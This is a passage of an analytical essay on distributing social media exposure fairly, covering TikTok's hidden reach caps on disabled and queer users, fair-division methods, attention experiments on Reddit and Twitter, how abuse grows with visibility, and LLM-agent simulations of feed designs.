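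The doctrine has trouble when a platform can't bring everyone up to the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 10 views, four authors have 9 each, a fifth has none, and the platform has 4 views to give out. If it wants as many authors as possible to have enough, it will give one view to each of the four and nothing to the fifth. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* argues that the doctrine needs to give some priority to the worse off to deal with problems in Frankfurt's original arguments.

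Because a guaranteed minimum could also endanger people in hiding, it has to be an offer that they can refuse.

### What a right to decline adds

Suppose a platform can give ten authors a larger audience. This would make six of them better off by 2 units of welfare each and the other four worse off by 3 each. If all ten get the larger audience, the gains and losses cancel. If the authors know how it would affect them and can refuse, the four decline and the total gain is 12. The platform does not have to find out who would be harmed, because the authors' choices separate the two groups.

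Letting authors choose whether to accept an audience also gives the platform some information about how exposure affects them. A ranking score like X's has no term for that effect.

Exposure will often be unequal when people can decline an audience. If two of five authors decline and the others get 33, 33 and 34 views, the Gini index is 0.40, although nobody was denied an audience. Among the three who accepted, it is below 0.01. An engineer who wants to test for fair opportunity should therefore compare only authors who want an audience and make equally good posts.

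People can decline part of an audience and accept the rest. Lazar describes a scale on which a platform can reduce a post's reach. The post can be eligible for everyone's feed, for the feeds of a group wider than the author's followers, for followers' feeds only, or for some followers' feeds, or it can be visible only to people who visit the author's profile. Lazar describes platforms using this scale, but authors could set it themselves. A teacher might offer lesson plans to everyone and holiday pictures only to followers.

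### TikTok's hidden limits on "vulnerable" users

TikTok made this choice for some of its users without telling them. *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities* (Köver and Reuter, 2019), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, drew on leaked moderation guidelines and a source inside the company. A rule on "imagery depicting a subject highly vulnerable to cyberbullying" covered people whose physical or mental condition might attract harassment. Under the rule, moderators had to treat these people's videos as a risk, whatever the content.

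TikTok limited these videos in two ways. The label "Risk 4" kept a video within the country where its author had uploaded it. For someone in Germany, this cut the possible audience from about a billion people to 5.5 million. If TikTok thought the person especially vulnerable, moderators tagged the video "Auto R" after 6,000 to 10,000 views. Once a tagged video passed a set number of views, TikTok stopped recommending it in the "For You" feed, where most authors hope to find an audience. The guidelines listed facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome as examples of relevant conditions. Moderators had about half a minute to decide whether a person in a 15-second video had such a condition.

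The company also kept a list of 24 "special users" whose videos it capped automatically. Some wrote about autism or disability, and others were fat and confident about it. Many displayed a rainbow flag or described themselves as lesbian, gay or non-binary.

A spokeswoman told netzpolitik.org that TikTok had adopted the rules early on to counteract bullying. She said the company had never meant them as a long-term solution, had realised they were "not the right approach" and had since replaced them. But the documents show that the rules were in force until at least September 2019, and the source said decision-makers in China had dismissed repeated objections from staff. TikTok would not say whether it had consulted disabled people's organisations. The Guardian's *TikTok owns up to censoring some users' videos to stop bullying* (2019) brought the admission to a wider audience that December.

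Someone who judges exposure only by its effects has to take TikTok's reasoning seriously, because a larger audience can bring more abuse. The Gini index wouldn't reveal a problem with the policy either if the capped videos' lost views went to authors with smaller audiences, because exposure would then have become more equal.

One of the 24 users was Annika, a 21-year-old kindergarten worker who posted videos of herself dancing. About a year earlier, two of the videos had gone viral, and her following had grown from 800 to 10,000. She received hateful comments for two to three months, some telling her to kill herself. She learned from the journalists that she was on the list. Köver and Reuter report that, despite the comments, she thought TikTok's protection unnecessary. By then she had more than 22,000 followers, and she said that people who saw her as a role model had made her stronger.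 She accepted that some people can't cope with such hatred, but insisted that she could.

If TikTok had offered its two limits as settings, Annika could have left them off and a more fragile author could have turned them on. The company would not have needed to guess anyone's diagnosis or keep a list of gay users. The inclusion activist Raul Krauthausen told netzpolitik.org that disabled people, like everyone else, differ in how well they deal with abuse. TikTok would have to offer the settings to all authors, since offering them only to disabled people would still single them out.

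Choice would not have removed the abuse, though. Constantin Grosch of the disability organisation AbilityWatch wanted measures aimed at the bullies instead of their victims. If disabled dancers have to put up with death wishes to reach an audience and other dancers don't, the two groups don't have the same opportunity, even if both are given the same choice. Similarly, employers who let men harass their female colleagues don't offer women a fair chance of a job merely by allowing them to apply. If many disabled authors declined an audience, TikTok would therefore have a reason to look at its moderation, and could not conclude that disabled people care less about being seen.

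### Dividing what some people want and others don't

A yes or no says little about how much someone wants an audience, or which audience they want. Economists who study fair division have worked out how to use more detailed valuations. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017), in *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, were, to their knowledge, the first to cover a collection of items that can be good for some people and bad for others. (Manna is the economists' word for things to be shared that nobody had to earn.)

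Their simplest example has two people and two items, which can be recast as views. Suppose a platform has 100 views from people in a certain town and 100 from people elsewhere to divide between two authors who live in the town. One is a plumber, who gains 1 unit of welfare from the local views and loses 2 from the distant ones, which bring enquiries she can't use. The other has left a strict religious community in the town and writes about it under a false name. She gains 1 from the distant views and loses 2 from the local ones, because a neighbour might recognise her. If each gets half of both audiences, each gains ½ and loses 1, so both would have been better off with no views. If the plumber gets all the local views and the other author gets all the distant ones, both gain 1.

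Each author gets 100 views in total under both the good division and the bad one, so the Gini index of total views is 0 for both. If we compute the index separately for each audience, it is 0 for the bad division and 0.5 for the good one.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues use the same numbers to show that a popular test of fairness can fail. The test asks whether everyone likes their share exactly as much as some common bundle. A bundle with $a$ batches of local views and $b$ batches of distant ones is worth $a - 2b$ to the plumber and $b - 2a$ to the writer. Together that makes

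$$(a - 2b) + (b - 2a) = -(a + b)$$

which is never above zero, while the good division is worth 2. No common bundle can match it, so equal shares are the wrong benchmark for these two authors.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues study a method called competitive division. Everyone gets the same budget of artificial money, and the organiser sets prices at which people's preferred purchases exactly use up the stock. If each batch of views costs one whole budget, the plumber buys the local batch and the writer buys the distant one. With equal budgets, nobody prefers another person's purchases to their own, since they could have bought the same things. Nobody does worse than they would with an equal share of everything.

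The method also needs little information from people who want to refuse. If each person's gains and losses are proportional to the amount received, and someone else wants the item, the strength of a refuser's dislike makes no difference. The writer gets no local views whether they would harm her by 2 units, 200 or none, so she does not have to tell the platform how dangerous they are, and she would gain nothing by exaggerating the danger.

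When people also have to share burdens, competitive division can leave all of them worse off. Suppose two volunteer moderators of a forum must review two queues of abusive comments. Each would lose 1 unit from taking one queue and 4 from taking the other, but the easier queue is different for each of them. They also share a prominent slot for their own posts. If the whole slot is worth 4 units to each of them, each can take their easier queue and half the slot, and end up 1 unit ahead. If it is worth 2, they break even, and if it is worth less than 2, competitive division leaves both worse off. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that competitive division never makes one person gain from the whole arrangement while another loses.

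Now suppose there is no slot, so each moderator simply loses 1 by doing the easier queue, and the abuse in one queue falls by eight ninths. This can leave a moderator worse off if the forum guarantees that nobody does worse than with half of all the work. The moderator with the unchanged queue loses 1 by doing all of it, but would lose only 0.72 by doing half of all the remaining work. To meet the guarantee, the forum must give at least 28% of that queue to the other moderator, who loses at least 1.11 by doing it, compared with 1 before the abuse fell. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that no efficient method with a single outcome can give this guarantee and always avoid such cases. When goods are divided instead of burdens, competitive division avoids them. Lazar's demand for a fair distribution of burdens is therefore harder to satisfy than his demand about positive attention, even for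 people who agree on what is fair.

### An auction for places in the feed

Lee and Sundaram (2026), in *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks*, propose a feed in which authors bid against one another for readers' attention, using credits instead of money. An author states how much views of a post are worth, from 0 to 1, and software bids on the author's behalf for a place in each follower's feed. The highest bids win, and each winner pays the highest losing bid. If a reader has time for three posts and the bids are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, the top three appear and each of their authors pays 0.3.

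Winning uses up credits, so authors have a reason to save them for posts they care about. A tax also takes credits from authors whose posts score badly on measures like toxicity or misinformation, and redistributes them in favour of authors whose posts score well.

Lee and Sundaram simulated the auction on three artificial networks of 100 people and on a real network of 1,005 people who had exchanged emails at a European institution. They tried short-sighted bidding software, which looks only one round ahead, and far-sighted software, which accounts for the credits' value in all later rounds. On the email network, authors valued the views they received 36% more highly under the auction than under the comparison feeds. The table gives the Gini index of views per author.

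| Feed | Everyone has equally many followers | Separate communities | A few authors have most followers | Email network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, short-sighted | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Auction, far-sighted | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Ranked by readers' interest | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Timeline | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

Both auctions distributed exposure more equally than ranking by interest did on the email network and on the artificial network where a few authors had most of the followers. On the other two artificial networks, the far-sighted auction was clearly less equal. When everyone has the same number of followers and readers find all posts equally interesting, the remaining inequality comes from the feed. The far-sighted auction probably gives more views to authors who care more about being seen. Someone who believes in fair opportunity has no objection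 to that, even though it increases inequality as measured by the Gini index.

The short-sighted auction was usually the most equal, but it also did less for authors. Its software often spends whatever credits an author has, however much the author values the post. So part of its equality comes from ignoring authors' wishes, which the auction was meant to take into account. The timeline ignores those wishes entirely and doesn't deliberately favour anyone, yet it had the most unequal result on the email network.

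The design has two weaknesses as a way of giving people a fair chance. Posts go only to followers, so an author without any has nothing to bid for. With the far-sighted software, each author's starting budget is large enough to bid the maximum on every follower's feed, so authors with more followers start with more credits. Competitive division, in contrast, gives everyone the same budget.

The auction also gives authors no way to refuse an audience. Bids can't go below 0, and a reader with time for every available post will see even those with bids of 0. The writer with a false name would therefore still appear in her neighbours' feeds on quiet days. The platform can fix this by letting her opt out of the auction for those readers' feeds. Competitive division shows that the platform doesn't need to know the size of her loss.

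### Choosing before the result is known

All these methods rely on authors knowing what an audience will do for them. Lee and Sundaram concede that authors probably don't know exactly how much they value a post, and someone who has never had more than 200 views can hardly imagine a million.

However, choice can help even when authors are not very good judges. Suppose that each of the ten authors who could have a larger audience has a one-in-four chance of choosing wrongly. On average, 4.5 of the six who would benefit accept, along with one of the four who would be harmed. The expected gain is 9 − 3 = 6. This is half of what perfect judgement would achieve, but better than giving the audience to everyone or to no one. In this example, choice stops helping only when authors do no better than a coin toss.

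Errors do more damage when they all go in the same direction. If everyone accepts because they dream of fame, the losses of the four who suffer cancel the gains of the six who benefit, and the right to decline makes no difference. Lazar warns that platforms shape their users' preferences, which is a reason to expect this. An author may want more views only because they have spent years watching a count of their likes. Clear information about what happened to similar authors could help. Letting a moderator decide instead is no safer, since TikTok's moderators had only half a minute to decide, while Annika had been through two viral videos and months of abuse.

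A harder problem is that authors must accept before anyone knows whether the exposure will be good or bad. The same joke can delight one group of strangers and enrage another. Suppose a post has an even chance of bringing its author a gain of 10 or a loss of 20. The expected result is a loss of 5, so a cautious author would refuse. If the author can stop the recommendations after suffering a quarter of the harm, the expected result becomes ½ × 10 − ½ × 5, a gain of 2.5. A right to withdraw can therefore make accepting sensible. TikTok's software already tagged some videos after several thousand views. At that point, TikTok could have told the authors how people were responding and let them decide whether to continue.

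Withdrawal protects people only from harm that builds up gradually. Once a few strangers have worked out where the writer lives, no setting can make them forget it, and people may have copied a post long before its author has second thoughts. Only the decision made before posting can prevent this kind of harm, which is a good reason to make a small audience easy to choose.

An author also can't consent for other people. A parent may accept a million views for a video of a crying child, but the child will have to live with the result. Lazar similarly argues that users' agreement to a platform's rules does little to justify the harm those rules cause to people who never agreed. He also doubts that users' own consent is worth much when leaving means losing touch with everyone else on the network.

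### Who decides which attention is positive

If authors decide for themselves which attention is positive, they could use a right to decline exposure to escape scrutiny. A minister, for example, would refuse every reader who might criticise a new law. Lazar cares especially about the public's ability to hold powerful people to account, so the right can't extend to what others say about an author. It is safest when it covers only whether the platform recommends the author's own posts, and even then it is perhaps weaker for people in office.

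Letting authors decline an audience also doesn't protect readers. Someone promoting a fraudulent investment will always accept a larger audience. The platform needs a separate reason to withhold that audience, and Lazar's theory offers readers' interest in accurate beliefs as that reason.

Smith and Archer (2020), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Attention Economy*, suggest a standard that depends less on what the author enjoys and more on the attention people deserve as sources of knowledge. They point out that someone can have too much attention of one kind and too little of another. A disruptive pupil may take up most of a teacher's time, yet nobody in the classroom considers what the pupil has to say. An author in a pile-on can likewise get a million views from people who are only there to laugh. By this standard, a harsh but careful rebuttal is positive attention, because the critic takes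 the author's claims seriously, while an affectionate comment that ignores them may not be.

A platform would find this difficult to measure. Impressions don't show why someone looked, and a reply might be a rebuttal or a sneer. Someone has to decide what counts as abuse and apply that definition to millions of posts, and people will disagree about it. Lazar doesn't want private companies to settle such questions by themselves. He argues that even if an AI system governed all public communication, served everyone's interests and distributed the benefits fairly, we would still have to ask what gives it the right to rule. He answers that the goals should be ones that people with different values can accept, with democratic authorisation for the judgements that remain contested. A public process would then define abuse, and each person would decide whether to face a crowd of strangers.

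## What additional exposure does to the author who receives it

The default position assumes that an author gains from each additional view and that a little-known author gains more than a famous one. Researchers have tested this indirectly, by checking whether authors post more after they get more attention. In *Crowdsourcing, Attention and Productivity* (2008), people uploaded more videos after periods when they had received more views. That correlation could arise because keen contributors attract more viewers, so later researchers looked for attention that arrived by chance or assigned it at random.

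### Viral posts and planted comments on Reddit

Srinivasan (2023), in *Paying Attention*, analysed two billion posts on Reddit, where readers vote posts up or down. Most Reddit users are anonymous and the site paid them nothing, so a popular post brought its author little besides attention. Srinivasan counted a post as viral if it reached the top fifth, which took only 21 more upvotes than downvotes. After their first viral post, people went from about one post a month to three, and readers liked the new posts as much as the old ones. People who had written an ordinary post showed no such change. The increase started abruptly the day after the viral post and then faded, so a gradual gain in skill seems unlikely to explain it. However, posting had already risen slightly in the two days before the viral post.

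How viral a post had been hardly affected its author's response. Authors whose posts got more than 531 upvotes responded about as strongly as those whose posts got 21 to 26. Srinivasan found the same pattern among 9,000 people on TikTok, who nearly tripled their output after a viral video, though some may have been hoping for money or fame.

Srinivasan then ran an experiment that followed about 90,000 Reddit users. A program randomly selected 2% of new posts in twelve forums on subjects such as cats, wildlife photography and idle questions. Bot accounts added three or six short, friendly comments written by a language model to each selected post. Authors who got three comments wrote about 15% more posts over the next week than authors who got none.

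Six comments had no detectable effect. Readers seem to have found that many comments suspicious, since they downvoted them more often and were 61% more likely to accuse the commenters of being bots. Srinivasan found that comments readers received well increased posting, while those they received badly reduced it. He made this comparison only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main finding. The six-comment result can't show diminishing returns, because the quality of the attention changed along with the amount.

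### Larger experiments on Facebook and Twitter

Two platforms have directly given randomly chosen authors more exposure. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) describes a test in which Facebook showed the posts of 2% of its producers to their followers more often. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports a test on 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks in September 2021, Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of a third of these users' tweets by 16 and left the rest unchanged. Authors couldn't see their impressions, so they could respond only to the extra likes, retweets and replies, or to new followers.

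| Experiment | Extra attention | Change in number of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, planted comments | Three comments | About +15% |
| Facebook, more views from followers | 26% more likes, 9% more comments | +0.19% |
| Twitter, ranking scores multiplied by 16 | 170% more engagements on average | +1.7% |

The responses on Facebook and Twitter are tiny. An earlier Facebook experiment, which Srinivasan cites, found that a 10% rise in feedback led to 0.7% more posts, but the response per extra like in the later test was only about a tenth as strong. The effect on Reddit may be larger partly because Srinivasan avoided forums where nearly every post draws a big response, and three comments are a lot to someone who expected none.

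Most of the extra engagement on Twitter went to a small number of accounts, although Twitter had multiplied every boosted user's scores by the same amount. Mean engagement over the two weeks was 724 for boosted users and 269 for the others, but the median was 8 in both groups, and the 75th percentile was 46 against 40. An engineer who tries to help small authors by raising their scores should check whether anyone sees the posts.

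Mummalaneni and colleagues also estimated how users respond to one additional engagement. If we divide the average rise in tweets by the average rise in engagement, we get one more tweet for nearly 700 engagements. Their statistical model, which gives every user equal weight, implies one more tweet for every 24. The division mostly reflects the accounts that gained the most engagement, so we would expect a gap in this direction if another like matters less to people who already get many. But the model's estimates vary widely between users, and at least a quarter are negative.

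The 1% of users whose time on Twitter rose most per engagement had a median of 127 followers, compared with 98 for everyone else. They also tended to have older accounts and to use them less regularly. Extra attention seems to have brought back people who were drifting away from Twitter more than it encouraged people who had never had an audience.

None of this evidence shows what would happen if a platform gave many small authors an audience at once. The boosted users were only about 0.8% of active Twitter users, and they gained by moving ahead of other people. As Mummalaneni and colleagues point out, multiplying everyone's scores by 16 would not change the order of the feed.

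### Why posting more is weak evidence of being better off

People post more when they get attention, and Srinivasan infers from this that they value it. Economists call this revealed preference, and Srinivasan warns that it overstates the benefit if social media is addictive, or if people take part only because everyone else does. Someone may also post more to answer critics. Annika, the dancer on TikTok's list of "special users", kept posting through months of abuse, including death wishes. A researcher who looked only at how much she posted would not have seen the abuse.

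The flat part of the Reddit curve is also hard to interpret. People decide whether to post again based on how much attention they expect the next post to get. An author who got 531 upvotes may regard them as a fluke and expect 25 next time, much like an author who got 25 before. The two would post equally often, even if each upvote were worth as much to them as the last. Srinivasan acknowledges that the curve can be read as a response to expected attention only if expectations rise in proportion to the size of the success. Limited free time could also flatten the curve, since few people can write ten times as many posts however much they enjoyed the response.

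The attention in these studies was also unusually friendly. Srinivasan's analysis would not count a Reddit post as viral if it had a thousand readers but more downvotes than upvotes. The planted comments were positive by design, and Facebook's extra views came from people who had chosen to follow the author. These results are most relevant to a platform that finds an author more readers who like their work. A platform that equalizes exposure by showing posts to random strangers may get different results.

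Srinivasan then builds a mathematical model of a platform that decides how much low-quality content to show. Readers dislike such content, but some people will post only if they can count on an audience even for a bad post, and some of what they write will be good. If the first few views matter enough to authors, the platform attracts the most readers by showing some of the bad content. Someone who also cared about authors' welfare would show at least as much, and possibly more. This is a stronger argument for flattening than one that ignores readers' losses. But Srinivasan assumes that more impressions always make an author better off, so the model isn't evidence that they do.

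### When reach brings income

For authors who want to earn a living, extra views can be worthless until their total views pass a threshold. Srinivasan reports that in 2023, TikTok's Creator Fund was open only to people with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the previous 30 days. A creator who went from 30,000 monthly views to 60,000 earned nothing from the fund, while one who went from 90,000 to 120,000 could start earning if they also had enough followers.

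The threshold for earning money from exposure depends on the platform and on the author's source of income. According to Srinivasan, Snapchat and TikTok shared revenue only with very successful users, whereas YouTube and Twitch shared it widely. Reddit, Facebook and Instagram paid ordinary users nothing directly. An author who sells something does not need to qualify for payments from the platform. For example, a piano teacher with forty readers may find a pupil among them. Views below the threshold can also help an author reach it later, particularly if some of the viewers become followers.

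More views per article don't guarantee a writer more income, even when pay depends on views. Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned writers at a Kenyan news outlet to contracts that paid either per click or per article. The writers paid per click got about three times as many views per article and earned more per article, but they published 74% fewer articles, so their total earnings fell. They also shifted from local news towards attention-grabbing politics. The experiment changed how the outlet paid writers, so it doesn't measure what one more view is worth.

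### How abuse grows with visibility

A famous author can receive more abuse than an unknown one simply because more people are looking. To find out whether each view becomes more dangerous as an audience grows, we have to separate three quantities:

$$\text{hostile messages} = \text{views} \times \frac{\text{messages}}{\text{views}} \times \frac{\text{hostile messages}}{\text{messages}}$$

If the number of messages per view and the hostile share of those messages stay the same, the abuse an author receives grows in proportion to views. If the hostile share rises and readers write just as often, abuse grows faster than views. Researchers outside the platforms can rarely see views, so most of them measure the hostile share of messages and compare it with the author's number of followers.

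*Politicians in the line of fire* (Rheault, Rayment and Musulan, 2019) used software to classify 2.2 million tweets to Canadian ministers and US senators, counting insults, swearing and threats as uncivil. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, received over 11,000 uncivil tweets in a month, far more than a typical minister. Most of the difference arose because he received more tweets overall, with half of all the Canadian tweets addressed to him. About 13% of the tweets to him were uncivil, compared with 11% across the Canadian sample.

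The uncivil share of tweets rose with follower count, and in Canada it rose faster for women. Suppose 10% of the tweets to a minister are uncivil. Rheault and colleagues' coefficients imply that, with ten times as many followers, the share would be about 15% for a man and 24% for a woman. If the number of tweets also grew tenfold, the man would get about 15 times as many uncivil tweets as before, and the woman about 24 times as many. Among ministers with fewer than roughly 30,000 followers, men had the higher uncivil share. In the US estimates, women's share also rose faster, but it would overtake men's only at follower counts higher than any in the data.

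Later research supports the link between visibility and incivility more clearly than the difference between women and men. Lühiste, Praet and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Fame Not Matter?*, analysed over 23 million tweets to politicians in four countries, mostly from 2016 and 2017. The share of uncivil tweets was 19 percentage points higher for the most-followed members of the US Congress than for the least-followed, and about 6 points higher for the most-followed politicians in Spain and the UK. In the United States, the increase was similar for women and men. In Europe, it appeared only among men, because even women with few followers got uncivil tweets.

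Lühiste and colleagues also counted abuse per author. European women with fewer than 100 followers received a median of 7 uncivil tweets, while women with more than 10,000 received 418. For men, the medians were 1 and 529. The women's count rose about 60-fold while their audience grew at least 100-fold, which would mean less abuse per follower. But the researchers tracked candidates for the European Parliament for only four weeks and members of national parliaments for about ten months. If most of the politicians with the fewest followers were candidates, much of the rise comes from tracking the others for longer. The comparison between women and men with similar followings is more reliable.

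In *Journalists are most likely to receive abuse*, Burke-Moore, Williams and Bright (2024) examined 45.5 million tweets to 4,602 British members of parliament, footballers and journalists. In all three professions, people who were more prominent online received more abuse, and men received more than women. Politicians received the most abuse in total, but journalists were the most likely to receive it once the researchers had adjusted for other differences.

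Counting hostile messages can miss differences in their content. *Clicks and Stones* (Jarman, 2026) examined over three million tweets to US state legislators and found that the hostile share rose with visibility for both women and men. But a quarter of the hostile messages to the most visible women attacked or commented on them as women, for example by remarking on their looks. The equivalent figure for men was 15%. Jarman measured visibility by the number of messages a legislator received. Because a pile-on itself raises that number, cause and effect are hard to separate.

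The Loop's *Online toxicity and political equality* reports that in Germany, women, openly queer candidates and candidates with an immigration background were more likely to face attacks on their party or policies, regardless of how visible they were or how they behaved online. A platform that gives two little-known authors the same number of extra views may therefore expose one of them to much more hostility than the other.

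These studies did not assign followers at random. Outspoken politicians may attract both followers and insults, so a mild-mannered colleague given the same audience might not receive the same abuse. Follower count is also a rough measure of views, particularly on feeds that recommend posts to strangers. The rising hostile share is good evidence that prominent people receive more abuse, but weaker evidence that another thousand views would cause more abuse.

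### What authors say about being seen

In surveys, women in politics often report more abuse than men, while counts of messages often show the opposite. Jarman argues that the two methods measure different things, since people's reports also reflect the content of the abuse and its impact. Lühiste and colleagues cite surveys in which women candidates were more likely than men to say that online attacks frightened them. They also note that 50 members of the British parliament did not run again in 2019, and that some, mostly women, gave abuse and threats as a reason.

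Lühiste and colleagues suggest that an author who receives few messages is likely to notice even a couple of uncivil tweets, and may feel them more strongly than one who receives many. If so, as an author's audience grows, the number of hostile messages can grow faster than the audience while each one causes less distress.

Authors can also want the audience and suffer from it at the same time, as Annika did. One dancer's experience doesn't show how common that reaction is, but a survey could if it had separate questions about the abuse and the audience as a whole.

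### Which authors gain from another view

For hobbyists who receive friendly attention, the evidence fits a benefit that rises quickly and then levels off, like the √x function. This supports giving someone with no readers a small, interested audience, but it is a much weaker reason to give everyone equal exposure, because most of the response on Reddit had appeared by about 20 upvotes. On Twitter, most users barely changed their behaviour, so another view may do little to help or harm them.

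For people who depend on a platform's payments, the benefit jumps at the level of exposure where payments begin. For politicians and journalists, exposure may help at first and then harm, since they need publicity but attract more hostility as they become better known. None of these studies measured both benefits and harms for the same people, so we can't say when additional exposure starts to do more harm than good, or whether it ever does. An author whose identity draws attacks may be harmed by the first few strangers they reach, and spreading that kind of harm more widely would increase the total.

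A platform could answer many of these questions by inviting authors to join an experiment and randomly assigning each one no extra views, a hundred, ten thousand or a million. It would show some authors' posts to readers likely to be interested and others' to a cross-section of strangers. Because the platform has the impression counts, it could calculate hostile replies per view directly. It should also ask the authors about their income, safety and well-being after a week and again after six months. It should ask the same questions of the popular authors whose views it reduced to make room, because the studies described here provide almost no evidence about what those authors lose.

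This kind of experiment is feasible, since Hu, Huang and Zhang have worked with a short-video platform on two large randomised experiments, partly to test whether directing viewers to small creators helps them develop. The results of a new experiment would apply only to authors willing to accept a larger audience, but those are the authors who would receive one if people could decline. With 10,000 survey responses in each group, researchers could reliably detect a very small difference in well-being, about 0.04 standard deviations, but they would learn little about rare disasters. If one author in 10,000 has to move house after strangers publish their address, each group would contain only one such case on average, and the platform would have to search its complaint records for others.

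## What people see when exposure is spread more evenly

Whether readers gain or lose from seeing more lesser-known authors depends on how interesting and how hostile those authors' posts are compared with the ones they replace. Most of the evidence comes from comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones, because platforms usually offer a chronological feed as the alternative. This is an imperfect test of spreading exposure more evenly, since a chronological feed still gives more exposure to authors who post often or have many followers.

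### A simulated platform with 500 users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a social platform whose users were 500 language-model agents. Each agent had a persona, including age, income, religion, party and interests, based on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. In each of 10,000 steps, the software picked one agent at random, and that agent could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow another user. An agent's timeline held ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five from strangers. A stranger's post was more likely to appear if other agents had reposted it more often. They ran the platform five times and averaged the results.

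Followers and reposts soon became very unequally distributed, with Gini indexes of 0.83 and 0.94, and 10% of posts received 90% of all reposts. Agents mostly followed their own side. More partisan agents had slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.09. The first correlation accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes that other researchers had proposed, again with five runs each.

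| Version of the platform | Followers of the most-followed user | Average followers per user | Reposts of the most-reposted post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | 203 | 6.9 | 243 |
| Strangers' posts in chronological order | 56 | 6.9 | 57 |
| Popular posts played down | 132 | 7.4 | 121 |
| Posts from political opponents boosted | 188 | 6.9 | 181 |
| Posts with bridging qualities boosted | 168 | 5.9 | 180 |
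| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | 8.4 | 169 |
| User biographies hidden | 192 | 6.1 | 200 |

Chronological order reduced skew the most. The Gini index fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts. Since the average number of followers didn't change, the followers lost by the most popular users went to other users. But the link between partisan extremity and influence became stronger, and agents still followed their own side. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are ordinary, though they did not test this explanation.

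Making popular posts less prominent reduced skew by less and had no measurable effect on the advantage of partisan users. Boosting posts from political opponents had little effect because agents kept engaging with people who agreed with them. Hiding the counts led agents to repost and follow more readily, but the network ended up about as unequal and divided as before.

Bridging-based ranking promotes content that may help opposing groups understand each other. One version rewards posts that people on both sides approve of, which is roughly how X's Community Notes selects the corrections it displays. Larooij and Törnberg used another version, in which Google's Perspective software scores a post's text for qualities such as empathy and reasoning. Of the changes they tested, only this one substantially weakened the link between partisanship and influence, and it raised the share of follows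 that crossed political lines from about 8% to 13%. However, the Gini index rose slightly, because a small set of high-scoring posts took many of the available places. An engineer who looked only at the Gini index would choose the chronological feed over bridging, although bridging did more to limit the influence of extreme users.

Larooij and Törnberg trace all three problems to a feedback loop. A repost shows an author's work to new people, some of whom become followers, so the author's next post starts with a larger audience. Because agents tend to repost partisan content that provokes a reaction, the loop also favours extreme authors and keeps the two sides apart. Chronological order interrupts the loop because people can see a stranger's post even if no one has reposted it.

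They conclude that the problems may lie more in the basic design of social media than in its algorithms. Their results only partly support this. The base version already favoured strangers' popular posts, which is a simple form of algorithmic ranking, and removing that preference eliminated much of the skew. The argument is more convincing for political division, which hardly changed.

### How far simulated readers resemble real ones

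Larooij and Törnberg repeated the base version with two other language models and saw the same patterns, but they report the six changes only for GPT-4o-mini. They acknowledge that the simulation doesn't capture what using the platform is like. Each selected agent takes its turn even if its timeline is dull, so the simulation can't show readers leaving a boring feed, which could be the main drawback of flattening exposure on a real platform.

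Later simulations give reason to be cautious about the size of such effects, because the measured effect of a feed can change with the design of the simulation even when the feed stays the same. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compared ranked and chronological feeds under different simulation designs. Ranking could increase engagement, but the effect was hidden when agents reached the software's limit on actions. The effect also shrank when prompts asked agents to behave more realistically, and it depended on the size of the language model.

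Simulated readers may also be too sensitive to the order of posts. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 agents feeds of 40 posts. Adding two news posts at random positions led to 0.23 actions on news per agent in each round. Moving the same two posts to first and third place raised this to 1.62, about seven times as many. In Chan and colleagues' Reddit experiment, placing a post in the bottom half of ten cut the odds that people selected it by only about 40%. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ and some of Li and colleagues' news posts started much further down. But the agents processed the whole feed at once, so they could not have missed the lower posts because they stopped scrolling.

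Li and colleagues compared one of their simulation results with an experiment on people. In both the simulation and the experiment, adding news to a feed increased attention to news, and by a similar amount relative to the number of posts added. They didn't make this comparison for moving posts to the top. This suggests that simulations can indicate the direction of some effects, but the simulated fall in the Gini index from 0.83 to 0.51 does not predict what would happen on any real platform.

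### What audits of Twitter found

Early audits used automated accounts instead of real readers. For *More Accounts, Fewer Links*, Bandy and Diakopoulos set up eight accounts to imitate typical users during the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that Twitter's ranked timeline drew on a wider range of accounts than the chronological one. *Curating Quality?*, by the same researchers, reports that the ranked timeline had about half as many links to outside websites, with a slightly larger share of those links leading to "junk news". So a reader could see more authors and still get less information from outside Twitter. The wider range of accounts is also consistent with the greater inequality between friends that *Auditing Algorithmic Bias on Twitter* found, because a timeline can include more authors while giving most of its space to a few.

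Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, used a browser extension to record the posts that 463 volunteers saw in early 2023. They compared these with everything published by the accounts the volunteers followed. The Gini index was 0.72 for the posts those accounts published and 0.83 for the posts shown. The 10% of followed accounts that appeared most took up more than 70% of the space that posts from followed accounts received.

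Twitter's ranking may not account for all of this increase. Suppose ten friends publish one post each and a reader has time for two. The Gini index is 0 for posts published and 0.8 for posts shown, even if the two are picked at random. Any feed that shows only some of the posts, including a chronological one, will tend to look more unequal than the full set. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would need to compare feeds of the same length.

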